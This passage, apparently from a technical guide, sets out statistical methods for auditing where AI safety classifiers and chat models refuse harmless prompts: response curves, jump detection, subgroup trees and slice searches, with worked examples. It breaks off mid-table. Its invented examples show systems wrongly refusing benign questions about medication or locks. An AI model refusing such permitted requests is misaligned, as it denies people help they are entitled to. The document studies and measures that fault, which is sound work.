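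### Measuring the size and location of a jump

If the grid values are z₁, z₂ and so on, the size of the jump in prompt i's curve is the largest change between two neighbouring values:

Jᵢ = the largest value of |f⁽ⁱ⁾(z_(k+1)) − f⁽ⁱ⁾(z_k)| over all k

The jump's location is the gap between those two values. The auditor should also record whether the probability went up or down, and decide before looking at the curves how large a change must be to count as a jump. With a minimum of 0.5, the medication example has 20 jumps, all of size 0.80 and between two and three words. The ten prompts with staggered switches have ten jumps of size 1, one in each gap.

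Counting the jumps in each gap is often more useful than looking at the plot. With 100 prompts, the lines overlap so much that *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) calls the result a "spaghetti plot".

The size of a jump depends on the spacing of the grid. If a refusal probability falls steadily from 0.8 at 40 words to 0.1 at 200 words, a grid with only those two lengths gives a jump of 0.70. Halving the gaps twice splits that jump into four steps of about 0.18 each. An abrupt switch, however, stays about the same size no matter how fine the grid becomes. An auditor can't refine a count of alarming words this way, because there is no whole number between two and three.

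Goldstein and colleagues developed two further plots that make differences between curves easier to see. The first is the centred ICE plot. The auditor picks a reference value z* and subtracts each curve's height at that value:

f⁽ⁱ⁾_cent(z) = f⁽ⁱ⁾(z) − f⁽ⁱ⁾(z*)

All the curves then pass through zero at z*, so each shows only the change from that point. Suppose the first alarming word raises the classifier's output from 0.05 to 0.15 for one prompt, from 0.60 to 0.70 for another, and from 0.10 to 0.65 for a third. On an ordinary plot, the second prompt stands out because its curve is the highest throughout. On a centred plot, the first two curves coincide, with a rise of 0.10, and the third stands out with a rise of 0.55.

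Goldstein and colleagues found that the smallest or largest value of the feature usually works best as the reference. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) uses the centre of the range instead. For alarming words, zero is the natural choice because it means the unedited prompt. An error in the measurement at the reference value, z*, shifts the whole centred curve, so the auditor should run that version of the prompt more often than the others. The centred plot also hides how often the system refuses the unedited prompt. An auditor needs to know this, because a system that refuses a harmless unedited prompt 60% of the time already has a fault.

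The second is the derivative ICE plot, which shows the slope of each curve. On a grid, the slope is the change between neighbouring values divided by the distance between them:

sᵢ(k) = [f⁽ⁱ⁾(z_(k+1)) − f⁽ⁱ⁾(z_k)] / (z_(k+1) − z_k)

If the curves are parallel, their slopes at any given point are equal. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also plot the standard deviation of the slopes, which is large where the curves are far from parallel. In their simulation, Y changes by 10 times X₂ when X₃ crosses zero, and X₃ has no other effect. The average curve for X₃ was again flat, but the slopes varied widely where X₃ was between −0.025 and 0.025, so the plot showed where the predictions switch.

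In the medication example, the third alarming word gives 20 slopes of 0.80 and 80 slopes of 0.05, and their standard deviation is 0.30. In every other gap the standard deviation is zero. With the ten staggered switches, the standard deviation is 0.30 in every gap, because each gap contains one slope of 1 and nine of 0. If all the prompts jumped by 0.80 at the same place, the standard deviation would be zero, but the average curve would show the jump. An auditor therefore has to look at both the average slope and the standard deviation.

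The original software smooths each curve before calculating the slopes. This helps with noisy models but spreads a sudden switch over several values, so plain differences between neighbouring values are safer for an audit.

### Finding the switch with fewer queries

A fine grid is expensive when a feature can take many values. Suppose the system usually refuses a prompt at 40 words and usually answers it at 200, and the auditor wants to know where it switches, to within five words. A full grid needs 33 versions of the prompt. With bisection, the auditor tests the midpoint, keeps the half whose two ends still differ, and repeats:

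| Length tested | Result | Switch lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 120 words | Answers | 40 and 120 |
| 80 words | Refuses | 80 and 120 |
| 100 words | Refuses | 100 and 120 |
| 110 words | Answers | 100 and 110 |
| 105 words | Refuses | 105 and 110 |

Including the two ends, this takes seven versions. At eight runs each, that is 56 runs instead of 264.

Bisection can go wrong when results are noisy, because one mistaken result sends the search into the wrong half and later steps don't correct it. If the true refusal probability at a midpoint is 0.7, a single run gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. Using eight runs and counting four or more refusals as "refuses" lowers the error rate to about 6%.

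The method also finds a crossing point whether or not the curve jumps there. If the probability falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.1, bisection will still return a five-word interval, but the probability will drop by only about 0.02 within it. The auditor should therefore compare the refusal probabilities at the two ends of the final interval.

Bisection fails worst when the curve rises and falls. Suppose the system answers a prompt at 40 words and at 200 words but refuses it between 90 and 115. Because the system answers at both ends, there seems to be no switch to search for, and the refusals are missed. If the system switches three times between the ends, bisection finds one switch and gives no sign of the other two.

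A coarse grid reduces this risk. Testing every 20 words from 40 to 200 takes nine versions and, apart from noise, detects any band of refusals at least 20 words wide, though it can miss narrower ones. Two bisection steps between neighboring grid points then locate each switch to within five words. A prompt with one switch needs 11 versions, which is four more than pure bisection but a third as many as the full grid.

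### Probability and log-odds

Whether two curves are parallel can depend on the scale of the vertical axis. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and has no upper or lower limit. Suppose that adding one alarming word raises the log-odds of refusal by exactly 2 for every prompt:

| Refusal probability before | Refusal probability after | Rise in probability | Rise in log-odds |
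|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 2 |

On the probability scale, the word seems to matter far more for the middle prompt, which looks like an interaction, but there is no interaction on the log-odds scale. An interaction can also appear only on the log-odds scale. For example, a rise from 0.05 to 0.10 and a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 are equal in probability, but the first adds 0.75 to the log-odds and the second only 0.20.

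Research on human judgement has found that people are more likely to call a statement true if they have seen it before, and that this effect is usually largest for statements that seem neither plausible nor implausible. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, reanalysed two earlier studies using the probit scale, which resembles log-odds but is based on the normal curve. They concluded that repetition may add the same amount for every statement on that scale. The effect would then look larger for statements of middling plausibility only because probabilities have less room to change near 0 and 1.

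Some interactions remain on every scale that preserves order. If two prompts start at the same refusal probability and end at different ones, no such scale can make their curves parallel. In the medication example, both sets of prompts start at 0.05, and the third alarming word then adds 4.68 to the log-odds of the medication prompts and 0.75 to those of the others. Curves that move in opposite directions, as in Goldstein's simulation, also stay different on every such scale.

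Probability is the better scale for judging how much a jump matters, because it corresponds to how often people get refused. Log-odds help the auditor find out why the curves differ. If the curves become parallel when plotted in log-odds, the simplest explanation is that the feature shifts every prompt equally and some prompts started closer to the boundary. An operator might then adjust the threshold or the word's effect across all prompts, rather than look for something special about one topic.

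Log-odds are hard to estimate from a few runs. Like z, they are infinite at 0 and 1, so the auditor needs the same correction that Gupta and Tanwisuth used for d′. Even with the correction, going from no refusals to one in eight runs adds 1.22 to the log-odds, while going from four to five adds only 0.45. So a single chance refusal can look like a large effect on a prompt that the system almost always answers. An auditor can avoid this problem with a guard model that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" if the two logits are available, because the difference between them is exactly the log-odds.

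### Why attribution scores are no substitute

Feature attribution cannot reliably replace response curves, although it appears to need less computation. Methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients take one input and score each of its features for its contribution to the model's output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, in general, an auditor cannot safely conclude from a high score for alarming words that adding another would raise the refusal probability, or from a score near zero that it would not.

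Their result covers methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients both are. A method is complete if its feature scores add up to the model's output for the input minus the model's average output over a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function.

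An invented case with a single feature shows the difficulty. The baseline gives equal weight to zero, one, two, three and four alarming words, and the auditor wants to explain a prompt that contains two:

| System | 0 words | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.37 |

With one feature, completeness alone determines the score, which is 0.05 − 0.37 = −0.32 for both systems. Yet a third alarming word raises the refusal probability by 0.80 in system A and leaves it unchanged in system B. The auditor needs to know about this difference, which appears in the response curves but not in the scores.

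System B is contrived, but Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such pairs exist very widely. Choose any score and any behaviour near the input. If the class of possible models is rich enough, it contains a model with both. The proof works by changing the model away from the input, where some of the baseline lies, until the score comes out as required, while the behaviour near the input stays as it was. Any test that uses only the score therefore satisfies

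specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance that the test detects a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance that it correctly reports the behaviour as absent. Both are for the worst case over the models considered. Random guessing also achieves specificity = 1 − sensitivity, so the scores are not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the models can take complicated shapes, as neural networks can, and that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest. The scores are reliable for a linear model. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and a trained model may be better behaved.

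Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on neural networks trained on five sets of tabular data and three sets of images. They tested whether the scores could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the input sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. None of the models processed text, so the experiments don't show how often the scores would mislead someone auditing a safety classifier. The theorem still means that an auditor can't rely on the scores without another reason to trust them.

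The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to query the model repeatedly with changed inputs, which is how an auditor draws a response curve. They also worked out how many queries this can take. Suppose the output never changes faster than a rate L, and the auditor wants to detect a change of size ε somewhere in a range of length δ. A brief rise and fall of that size must take up at least a share r = 2ε/(Lδ) of the range, so n queries at random values will hit it with probability of at least

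1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

For a band of refusals 20 words wide in a range of 160 words, r is 1/8. Testing 18 random lengths gives a 90% chance of hitting the band, while testing nine evenly spaced lengths is certain to hit it. The number of queries needed grows quickly when several features change together. In one of their examples, with ten features and small effects, reaching 90% sensitivity takes about 20,000 queries. If the refusal probability jumps, it has no maximum rate of change, so the formula gives no guarantee until the auditor chooses the narrowest band worth finding.

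## Grouping prompts whose curves behave alike

Once an auditor has a response curve for each prompt, they can group the prompts with similar curves and describe each group in words. The description has to use features of the base prompts, such as topic and length, because a tester cannot write new prompts from the shape of a curve.

The medication example will serve again. The third alarming word raises the refusal probability from 0.05 to 0.85 for 20 prompts about medication and to 0.10 for 80 others, and the fourth changes nothing. Suppose the auditor has also tagged each base prompt as short or long:

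| Topic | Short | Long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Other | 35 | 45 | 80 |

### Colouring curves by a second feature

The simplest method is to plot all the curves and colour each one by a feature that the auditor did not vary. If the curves are coloured by topic, the ones that jump are exactly those for medication prompts. If they are coloured by length, short and long prompts appear both among the curves that jump and among those that don't, although short prompts are over-represented among the jumps.

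Each plot tests one feature, so 12 tags need 12 plots, and pairs of tags need another 66. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) adds that patterns become harder to see when a model contains complex interactions, even in coloured plots. The plots are still worth drawing for the two or three features the auditor most suspects.

### Clustering the curves first

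Britton (2019), in *VINE*, automated the search by clustering the curves and describing the clusters afterwards. For each varied feature, the method has three steps:

1. Calculate the slopes of every curve, and cluster the curves whose slopes are similar.
2. For each cluster, fit a decision tree with a single split that separates its members from everything else. The split becomes the description, such as "topic is medication" or "at most 40 words".
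3. Merge clusters whose descriptions use the same feature in the same direction, with cut-offs no more than 5% of the range apart.

Britton first compared the heights of the curves, but the resulting groups looked plainly wrong, probably because two curves with identical slopes can be far apart in height. In the medication example, the slopes differ sharply at the third alarming word, so clustering easily separates the two sets of prompts and the tree picks topic as the description.

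On hourly bike rental data, VINE showed that the usual rush-hour peaks were much weaker on weekends and holidays, although it hadn't been set up to examine working days. Britton also found that the descriptions were far less accurate for random clusters than for real ones, which suggests that the method does more than fit noise.

Britton writes that VINE does not work for text. An auditor can work around this because the clustering needs only the curves and the tree needs only a table of tags. The single split is a more serious limit. Suppose only the 15 short medication prompts jump. The best single split is still on topic, and "about medication" classifies 95 of the 100 prompts correctly. But a quarter of the medication prompts don't jump, and the description leaves out length.

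Merging can also undo the clustering, because VINE merges clusters based on their descriptions alone. If the curves for ten medication prompts jump up and the curves for the other ten jump down, the prompts form two clusters, and "about medication" is the best description of both. VINE then merges them, and the merged cluster's average curve is flat.

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, found a similar fault in a simulation. VINE divided the curves sensibly with two clusters, but when it started with five and merged them into three, some groups still mixed curves of different shapes. The user has to choose how many clusters to use, and VINE provides no way to determine the right number. The cluster descriptions can also overlap, because VINE fits a separate tree to each cluster.

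### Splitting the prompts by their features

REPID doesn't need a separate step to describe the groups, because it considers only groups that a feature can define. It chooses the split that makes the curves within each group most alike.

The first step is to centre each curve by subtracting its own mean over the *m* grid values:

f⁽ⁱ⁾_c(z_k) = f⁽ⁱ⁾(z_k) − (1/m) × [f⁽ⁱ⁾(z₁) + … + f⁽ⁱ⁾(z_m)]

This removes differences in height between the curves and keeps differences in shape. The centred plot in the previous section subtracted the value at one reference point instead.

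For a group of prompts N, let F_N(z_k) be the average of the centred curves at z_k. The risk of the group is the total squared distance between the curves and that average:

R(N) = Σ_k Σ_(i in N) [f⁽ⁱ⁾_c(z_k) − F_N(z_k)]²

The algorithm tries every possible split on every tagged feature, adds the risks of the two parts, and keeps the split with the lowest total. It then splits each part in the same way. Herbinger and colleagues prove that the risk depends only on interactions between the varied feature and the others. If alarming words have the same effect on every prompt, the risk is zero, however large that effect is.

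In the medication example, a medication prompt has a mean refusal probability of (3 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.85) / 5 = 0.37, and any other prompt has a mean of (3 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.10) / 5 = 0.07. Subtracting these gives the centred curves:

| Centred curve | At 0, 1 and 2 words | At 3 and 4 words |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | −0.32 | 0.48 |
| Other | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| Average of all 100 | −0.08 | 0.12 |

Each medication curve is 0.24 below the average at three grid values and 0.36 above it at two, so its squared distance is 3 × 0.24² + 2 × 0.36² = 0.432. Each of the other curves is 0.06 above and then 0.09 below, which gives 3 × 0.06² + 2 × 0.09² = 0.027. The risk of the whole set is therefore

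20 × 0.432 + 80 × 0.027 = 8.64 + 2.16 = 10.8

Splitting on topic puts identical curves together, and the risk falls to 0.

For the split on length there is a shortcut. The two centred curves differ by 0.30 at three values and by 0.45 at two, so the squared distance between them is 3 × 0.30² + 2 × 0.45² = 0.675. A group of *n* prompts that contains *k* about medication has a risk of k(n − k)/n × 0.675. The formula reproduces the 10.8 for all 100 prompts, and it gives the risk of each half after a split on length:

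| Group | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 prompts | 20 × 80 / 100 × 0.675 | 10.8 |
| 50 short prompts | 15 × 35 / 50 × 0.675 | 7.1 |
| 50 long prompts | 5 × 45 / 50 × 0.675 | 3.0 |

The two halves add up to 10.1, so the algorithm splits on topic instead. Herbinger and colleagues express the reduction in risk as a share of the original risk and call this share the interaction importance. It is 100% for topic and about 6% for length.

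The 6% for length arises only because medication prompts are more often short; length itself does not affect these curves. If the auditor had never tagged topic, length would have been the best split available. A large risk left over after the best splits may therefore mean that a tag is missing, and reading the prompts whose curves lie furthest from their group's average is a good way to find it.

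Measurement noise also adds to the risk, because it makes the curves differ by chance. If the auditor estimates each refusal probability from eight runs, the noise adds about 3.3 in this example. Even the perfect split on topic would then leave a risk of about 3.3, so it would seem to explain only about three-quarters of the variation.

The risk measures any difference in shape, so a low value doesn't mean that the curves in a group have a jump. A steady climb from 0.05 to 0.85 also differs from a flat curve. After the split, the auditor still has to calculate the size and location of the largest step for each prompt in the group.

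### When to stop splitting

Further splits nearly always reduce the risk a little. Dividing the 100 prompts into halves at random would remove about 1% of it on average. Herbinger and colleagues suggest three stopping rules, which can work together:

- a maximum depth for the tree
- a minimum number of prompts in each group
- a minimum gain, where a group is split only if the gain is at least a share γ of the gain from the split before it

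In their simulations they used a maximum depth of six or seven, at least ten observations in each group and a γ of 0.15.

In the earlier case, only the 15 short medication prompts jump, and the other five behave like prompts on other topics. The risk of the whole set is now 15 × 85 / 100 × 0.675 = 8.6. Splitting on topic leaves a risk of 15 × 5 / 20 × 0.675 = 2.5 among the medication prompts and none among the rest, a gain of 71%. Splitting on length first would gain only 18%. Within the medication prompts, a split on length then removes the remaining 29% of the original risk, which is 0.42 times the previous gain and well above the minimum of 0.15 set by γ. The tree therefore isolates "short prompts about medication", which a single split in VINE could not express.

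But the minimum group size would block this split, since one of the two new groups has only five prompts. The auditor would have to lower the minimum or collect more long prompts about medication. An auditor looking for rare subgroups should base the minimum on the smallest subgroup worth finding. In a set of 1,000 prompts, a subgroup that makes up 2% has only 20 prompts, so a minimum of 30 would prevent the auditor from isolating it.

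The search is also greedy, meaning that it judges each split by its immediate gain. Suppose the system has a jump on short English prompts and on long Hindi prompts, and the set contains 25 prompts of each combination of length and language. Splitting on either length or language alone gains nothing, because half the prompts in each part still have a jump. The algorithm may then stop without splitting, although splitting on both features would separate the prompts with a jump from those without. If the initial risk is high and no single split helps, the auditor can try pairs of features.

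Herbinger and colleagues tested REPID on data with a known answer. The effect of one feature depended strongly on a second and more weakly on a third. REPID assigned 83.5% of the risk to the second feature and 14% to the third, and split on none of the three irrelevant features. In a model of survival on the *Titanic*, splits on sex, class, fare and port of embarkation explained 64% of the differences in how age affected the predictions. On real data, the splits may well leave about a third of the variation unexplained, as they did here, even when the leading features are clear.

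### Several varied features at once

REPID builds a separate tree for each varied feature, so an auditor who varies alarming words, padding and politeness could end up with three different ways of dividing the same prompts. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues' GADGET builds one tree for all the varied features. It adds up the risks across those features for each possible split and chooses the split with the lowest total.

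Suppose the risk is 10.8 for alarming words and 6.0 for padding. Splitting on topic removes all of the risk for alarming words and none for padding, which leaves a total of 6.0. Splitting on language leaves the risk for alarming words at 10.8 and reduces the risk for padding to 1.0, for a total of 11.8. GADGET therefore splits on topic first and then probably on language, and the resulting groups apply to both sets of curves. Because the totals add up squared distances over all grid values, a feature with 30 grid values would outweigh one with five. An auditor whose grids differ in size should divide each feature's risk by its number of grid values before adding.

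GADGET also accepts measures of a feature's effect other than response curves, such as accumulated local effects (covered in a later section on correlated features) and SHAP. SHAP scores are no substitute for response curves, though, when the auditor can query the system directly. GADGET works with any measure that, for each prompt, contains only the varied feature's own effect and its interactions with other features. Response curves must be centred to meet this condition, because the height of an uncentred curve also reflects everything else about the prompt.

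*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) shows that VINE, REPID and GADGET all look for regions in which the individual curves agree with their average, so that the average describes each member fairly. The curves can disagree because an individual curve includes a feature's interactions, while the average curve contains only the effect that remains once the interactions have been averaged out. VINE finds its regions by clustering, and the other two split on features. GRANITE generalizes the splitting approach to cover measures of feature importance and groups of features. It also removes splits that reduce the disagreement too little to justify an extra region.

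A few splits can remove most of the disagreement between individual and average curves. When the researchers used a gradient boosting model on the bike rental data, the disagreement fell to 30% of its original level with a tree one split deep, 12% at two and 4% at three, measured on data they had kept out of the search. A tree three splits deep has at most eight regions, few enough for an auditor to read.

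GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly from one region to the next, whether or not the curves themselves contain jumps. If an alarming word matters in prompts about medication but not in prompts about cookery, one split on topic is enough. If the word's effect fades gradually as prompts get longer, the tree needs many splits on length to approximate the fading, and any cut-off, such as 60 words, is partly arbitrary. All of these methods were developed for tables of data, so their published results give little evidence of how well they handle tags that a language model assigned and sometimes got wrong.

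### Searching refusal rates without curves

An older family of methods looks for subgroups with unusual error rates and needs no edited prompts. Campbell and colleagues did this by hand, reporting refusal rates for system hardening, malware analysis and log analysis. Automated methods try many combinations of features.

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe one called Slice Finder. A slice is a subgroup defined by one or more feature values, such as "topic is medication and length is short". Slice Finder compares the model's average loss (a measure of its error) in the slice with the loss in all the other examples. It reports slices for which the difference is statistically significant and the effect size is large enough:

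φ = √2 × (mean loss in slice − mean loss elsewhere) / √(σ² + σ′²)

Here σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the loss inside and outside the slice. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The method puts slices with the fewest conditions first, then the largest ones. In an audit of harmless prompts, the loss can be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer.

In *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification*, Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021) object that Slice Finder stops exploring once it reaches a slice that is bad enough. Adding a condition to a slice can raise or lower its error rate, so a slice may contain a worse subgroup. Their approach, first used in the tool DivExplorer, examines every combination of feature values that covers at least a chosen share of the data and calculates its divergence, which is the subgroup's rate minus the overall rate.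 In COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with scores for their risk of reoffending, the overall false positive rate was 9%. Among men under 25 with more than three prior offences it was 68%, a divergence of 59 points.

These methods depend on tags. *Domino* (2022) instead uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar items close together. It groups items by their embeddings and the model's errors, then generates a description of each group. It needs only black-box access to the model. Working without tags is useful for prompts because the auditor may not have thought of the right one, but someone still has to check the generated descriptions. *Divisi* (2025) is a notebook tool that finds subgroups quickly and lets the user refine them and see where they overlap. In a study with 13 practitioners, it helped them uncover surprising patterns.

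A search of refusal rates and a comparison of curves can give opposite answers about the same prompts. Suppose a set of 10,000 harmless prompts contains 200 about medication, 200 about picking locks and 9,600 about other topics. In each topic, 95% of the prompts have at most two alarming words. These figures are invented:

| Topic | Refusal probability, 0–2 words | Refusal probability, 3–4 words | Refusal rate in the set | Effect size |
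|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 0.05 | 0.85 | 9% | 0.12 |
| Picking locks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 40% | 0.91 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.10 | 5% | – |

Slice Finder would report the prompts about picking locks and probably miss those about medication, whose effect size is below even the conventional "small". REPID would report the medication prompts and miss the lock-picking ones, because centring removes the height of the lock-picking curves and leaves flat lines that are almost indistinguishable from the curves for other topics. That omission matters because refusing 40% of harmless questions about locks is a fault.

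A slice search could find "medication with three or more alarming words", where the refusal rate is 85%, but the set has only about ten such prompts, or 0.1% of the total. That is below the minimum shares of 0.5% and 1.75% that Pastor and colleagues used in their examples to keep chance variation from dominating the results. Editing prompts solves this problem because the auditor can write as many versions with three alarming words as needed.

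The two approaches also combine well. Pastor and colleagues allow the outcome for each item to be any number, so an auditor can use the size of each prompt's jump as the outcome instead of whether the prompt was refused. In the earlier set of 100 prompts, the third alarming word raises the refusal probability by 0.20 on average and by 0.80 for prompts about medication, a divergence of 0.60. Short prompts have a divergence of 0.075. Prompts that are both short and about medication have a divergence of 0.60, the same as for medication prompts overall.

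Pastor and colleagues divide such a figure between its conditions using Shapley values, which average what each condition adds over every order of adding them. Shortness adds 0.075 if it is added first and nothing if it is added after topic, so its share is 0.0375. Topic gets the other 0.5625. The auditor can safely drop "short" from the description. In the same calculation for the young men in the COMPAS data, sex contributed little compared with age and prior offences.

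This combination is quick to run and easy to explain, and unlike a greedy tree it also checks pairs of features that have no effect individually. However, using a single number for each prompt discards the location of the jump. Recording upward and downward jumps separately for each gap between grid values restores most of the lost information.

### Regions where classifiers disagree

An operator replacing a classifier wants to know which prompts will get different decisions. If the auditor can send every prompt to both versions, the natural approach is to subtract one response curve from the other and group the differences. Chung and colleagues suggest the same approach for slices, using the new model's loss minus the old model's.

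For example, suppose the old version's refusal probabilities on a medication prompt are 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.85 and 0.85 as the number of alarming words goes from zero to four. The new version's are 0.05, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.85, so the differences are 0, 0.80, 0.80, 0 and 0. The update has moved the jump from the third alarming word to the first. A test that used only prompts with no alarming words or with three would show no change.

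Sometimes the auditor has only logs, in which each request went to one version or one of several classifiers. Lim, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Regions of Heterogeneity in Decision-Making via Expected Conditional Covariance*, developed a method for the equivalent problem with people, such as judges who decide different cases or doctors who treat different patients. Let Y be 1 if the classifier refused and 0 if it didn't, let X be the features of the prompt, and let G be 1 for classifiers in a chosen group and 0 for the rest. The method looks for a region S and a group G that make this quantity large:

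Q(S, G) = E[(Y − E[Y | X]) × G | X in S]

The term in round brackets is the difference between the actual decision and the average decision on such prompts. Q is therefore large where the chosen classifiers refuse much more often than the average classifier would. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts the chance of refusal from the prompt's features, without knowing which classifier handled it.
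2. Starting with all the prompts as the region, calculate each classifier's average difference from that prediction.
3. Put the classifiers with a positive average in the group.
4. Fit a second model that predicts, from the prompt's features, where the group's differences are largest, and keep the top share β of prompts as the new region.
5. Repeat from step 2, using the new region, until it stops changing.

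Suppose two versions of the classifier each receive a random half of the traffic. On short medication questions, which make up 10% of requests, the old version refuses 20% and the new one 80%. On everything else, both refuse 5%. The average refusal rate on the medication questions is 50%, so the new version is 30 points above it. With the new version as the group, Q is 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 inside that region and 0 outside it. Over all the traffic, Q is 0.015. If β is 10%, the algorithm should return the short medication questions.

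The method doesn't need a separate model for each decision-maker, which helps when there are many of them and little data on each. Lim and colleagues applied it to diabetes treatment by more than 400 doctors, who averaged fewer than nine cases each, and found regions of variation that matched existing clinical knowledge. This advantage matters less to an auditor who is comparing two versions of a classifier and has plentiful logs.

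It also assumes that nothing outside the recorded features influences both which classifier handles a request and whether that classifier refuses. This assumption often fails in a layered safety system. If a lightweight first stage sends suspicious requests to a stronger classifier, the stronger one will refuse more often simply because it receives worse requests. The auditor would have to include the first stage's score among the features, and even then could compare the classifiers only on requests that could have gone to either one.

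Each run finds disagreement in one direction. Suppose the new version is stricter about medication and more lenient about computer security. A group containing only the new version then has positive differences in one area and negative differences in the other, and the region found will cover at most one of these areas. The auditor should therefore remove that region and run the search again.

Knowing where two classifiers disagree isn't enough to tell which one is right. A new version that has stopped refusing harmless questions will disagree with the old one on those questions because it has improved. Two classifiers that rank all prompts identically but have different thresholds will also disagree, on the prompts that score between the thresholds. Where scores are available, comparing them can rule out a threshold difference before anyone looks for a topic-specific fault.

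The size of the region also affects the result, because a smaller region usually gives a larger Q. To choose the size, β, Lim and colleagues shuffle the labels showing who made each decision, rerun the search many times, and pick the value at which the real result stands out most from the shuffled ones. They still treat the resulting region as a hypothesis to test on independent data, since the search can find variation that isn't there.

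## Testing whether a subgroup and its jump are real

Suppose a search returns "short prompts about medication", with a jump at the third alarming word. The system may really treat those prompts differently, but the result could also have other causes, each of which an auditor can check for: too few runs, the number of subgroups the auditor tried, near-copies of one prompt counted as separate evidence, or a judge that mislabels medical answers.

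### Noise within a curve

The share of refusals in *n* runs varies by chance from one batch of runs to the next. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For the difference between two neighbouring points on a curve, it is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

If the true refusal probabilities are 0.3 and 0.5 and the auditor runs each version ten times, the standard error of the difference is √(0.021 + 0.025) = 0.21, slightly more than the difference of 0.2. With 94 runs of each version, the standard error falls to 0.07, and a test at the 5% level would detect the difference about 80% of the time. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a calculator for the sample size needed to detect a given difference.

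Detecting a large jump takes far fewer runs. For a jump from 0.05 to 0.85, ten runs per point give a standard error of 0.13, about a sixth of the jump. The auditor should therefore base the number of runs on the smallest jump worth finding.

The formula is unreliable when the refusal rate is near 0 or 1. If the system refuses in none of ten runs, the standard error is zero, as though the auditor were certain that it never refuses the prompt. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval instead. For no refusals in ten runs, the 95% Wilson interval is 0 to 0.28. In the paper's simulations, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 data points.

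Replies vary more between runs on some topics than on others. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four small open-weight models, varying the temperature and the random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one of the labels "refuse", "partial" and "comply". Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. By that standard, 89% of 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 hacking requests and none of 15 self-harm requests. An auditor who made only a few runs per point would find the most chance jumps among copyright prompts, and could mistake them for a real subgroup.

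Noise can also make a gradual curve appear to jump. Suppose a refusal probability rises evenly through 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With ten runs per point, the largest observed step will average about 0.4, twice the true step of 0.2. About 36% of such curves will show at least one step of 0.5 or more, the minimum for a jump in the earlier examples. With 30 runs per point, only about 3% will.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this noise but can turn a gradual rise in probability into a step. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that for a one-word answer, this setting rounds each probability to 0 or 1, because the model always picks the likelier word. For example, probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.45, 0.6 and 0.8 become 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The step matters to users only if the operator also runs the model at temperature zero.

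### A sigmoid or a step

In perception experiments, such as judging which of two lights is brighter, the share of people choosing one answer usually follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, as the difference grows. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, explains this by the effort of telling neighbouring values apart, and lists the logistic, cumulative Gaussian and Weibull functions as common choices for fitting the data. A chat model's refusals could also rise gradually, although Zhang's theory concerns human decisions. A classifier with a fixed threshold and no randomness always produces a step.

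An auditor can fit both shapes to one prompt's results. With *x* for the feature, *t* for the location of the change, and *a* and *b* for the refusal probabilities before and after it:

step: p(x) = a if x < t, and b if x ≥ t

sigmoid: p(x) = a + (b − a) / (1 + e^(−k(x − t)))

The number *k* sets the steepness. The middle 80% of the change happens over a distance of 4.4/*k*, which is 88 words if *k* is 0.05 per word and about 4 words if *k* is 1 per word.

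The best fit has the highest log-likelihood, which measures how probable the observed results would be under the curve. If the system refused r_j of n_j runs at the value x_j, then

LL = Σ_j [r_j ln p(x_j) + (n_j − r_j) ln(1 − p(x_j))]

A sigmoid can always do at least as well as a step, because a very steep sigmoid is a step. The comparison therefore needs a penalty for the extra parameter. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is 2 × (number of parameters) − 2 × LL, and lower is better. The step has three parameters and the sigmoid four. These figures are invented, with 20 runs at each length:

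| Refusals at | 60 words | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | AIC, step | AIC, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 18 | 17 | 13 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 129 | 121 |
| Prompt B | 18 | 18 | 17 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 92 | 94 |

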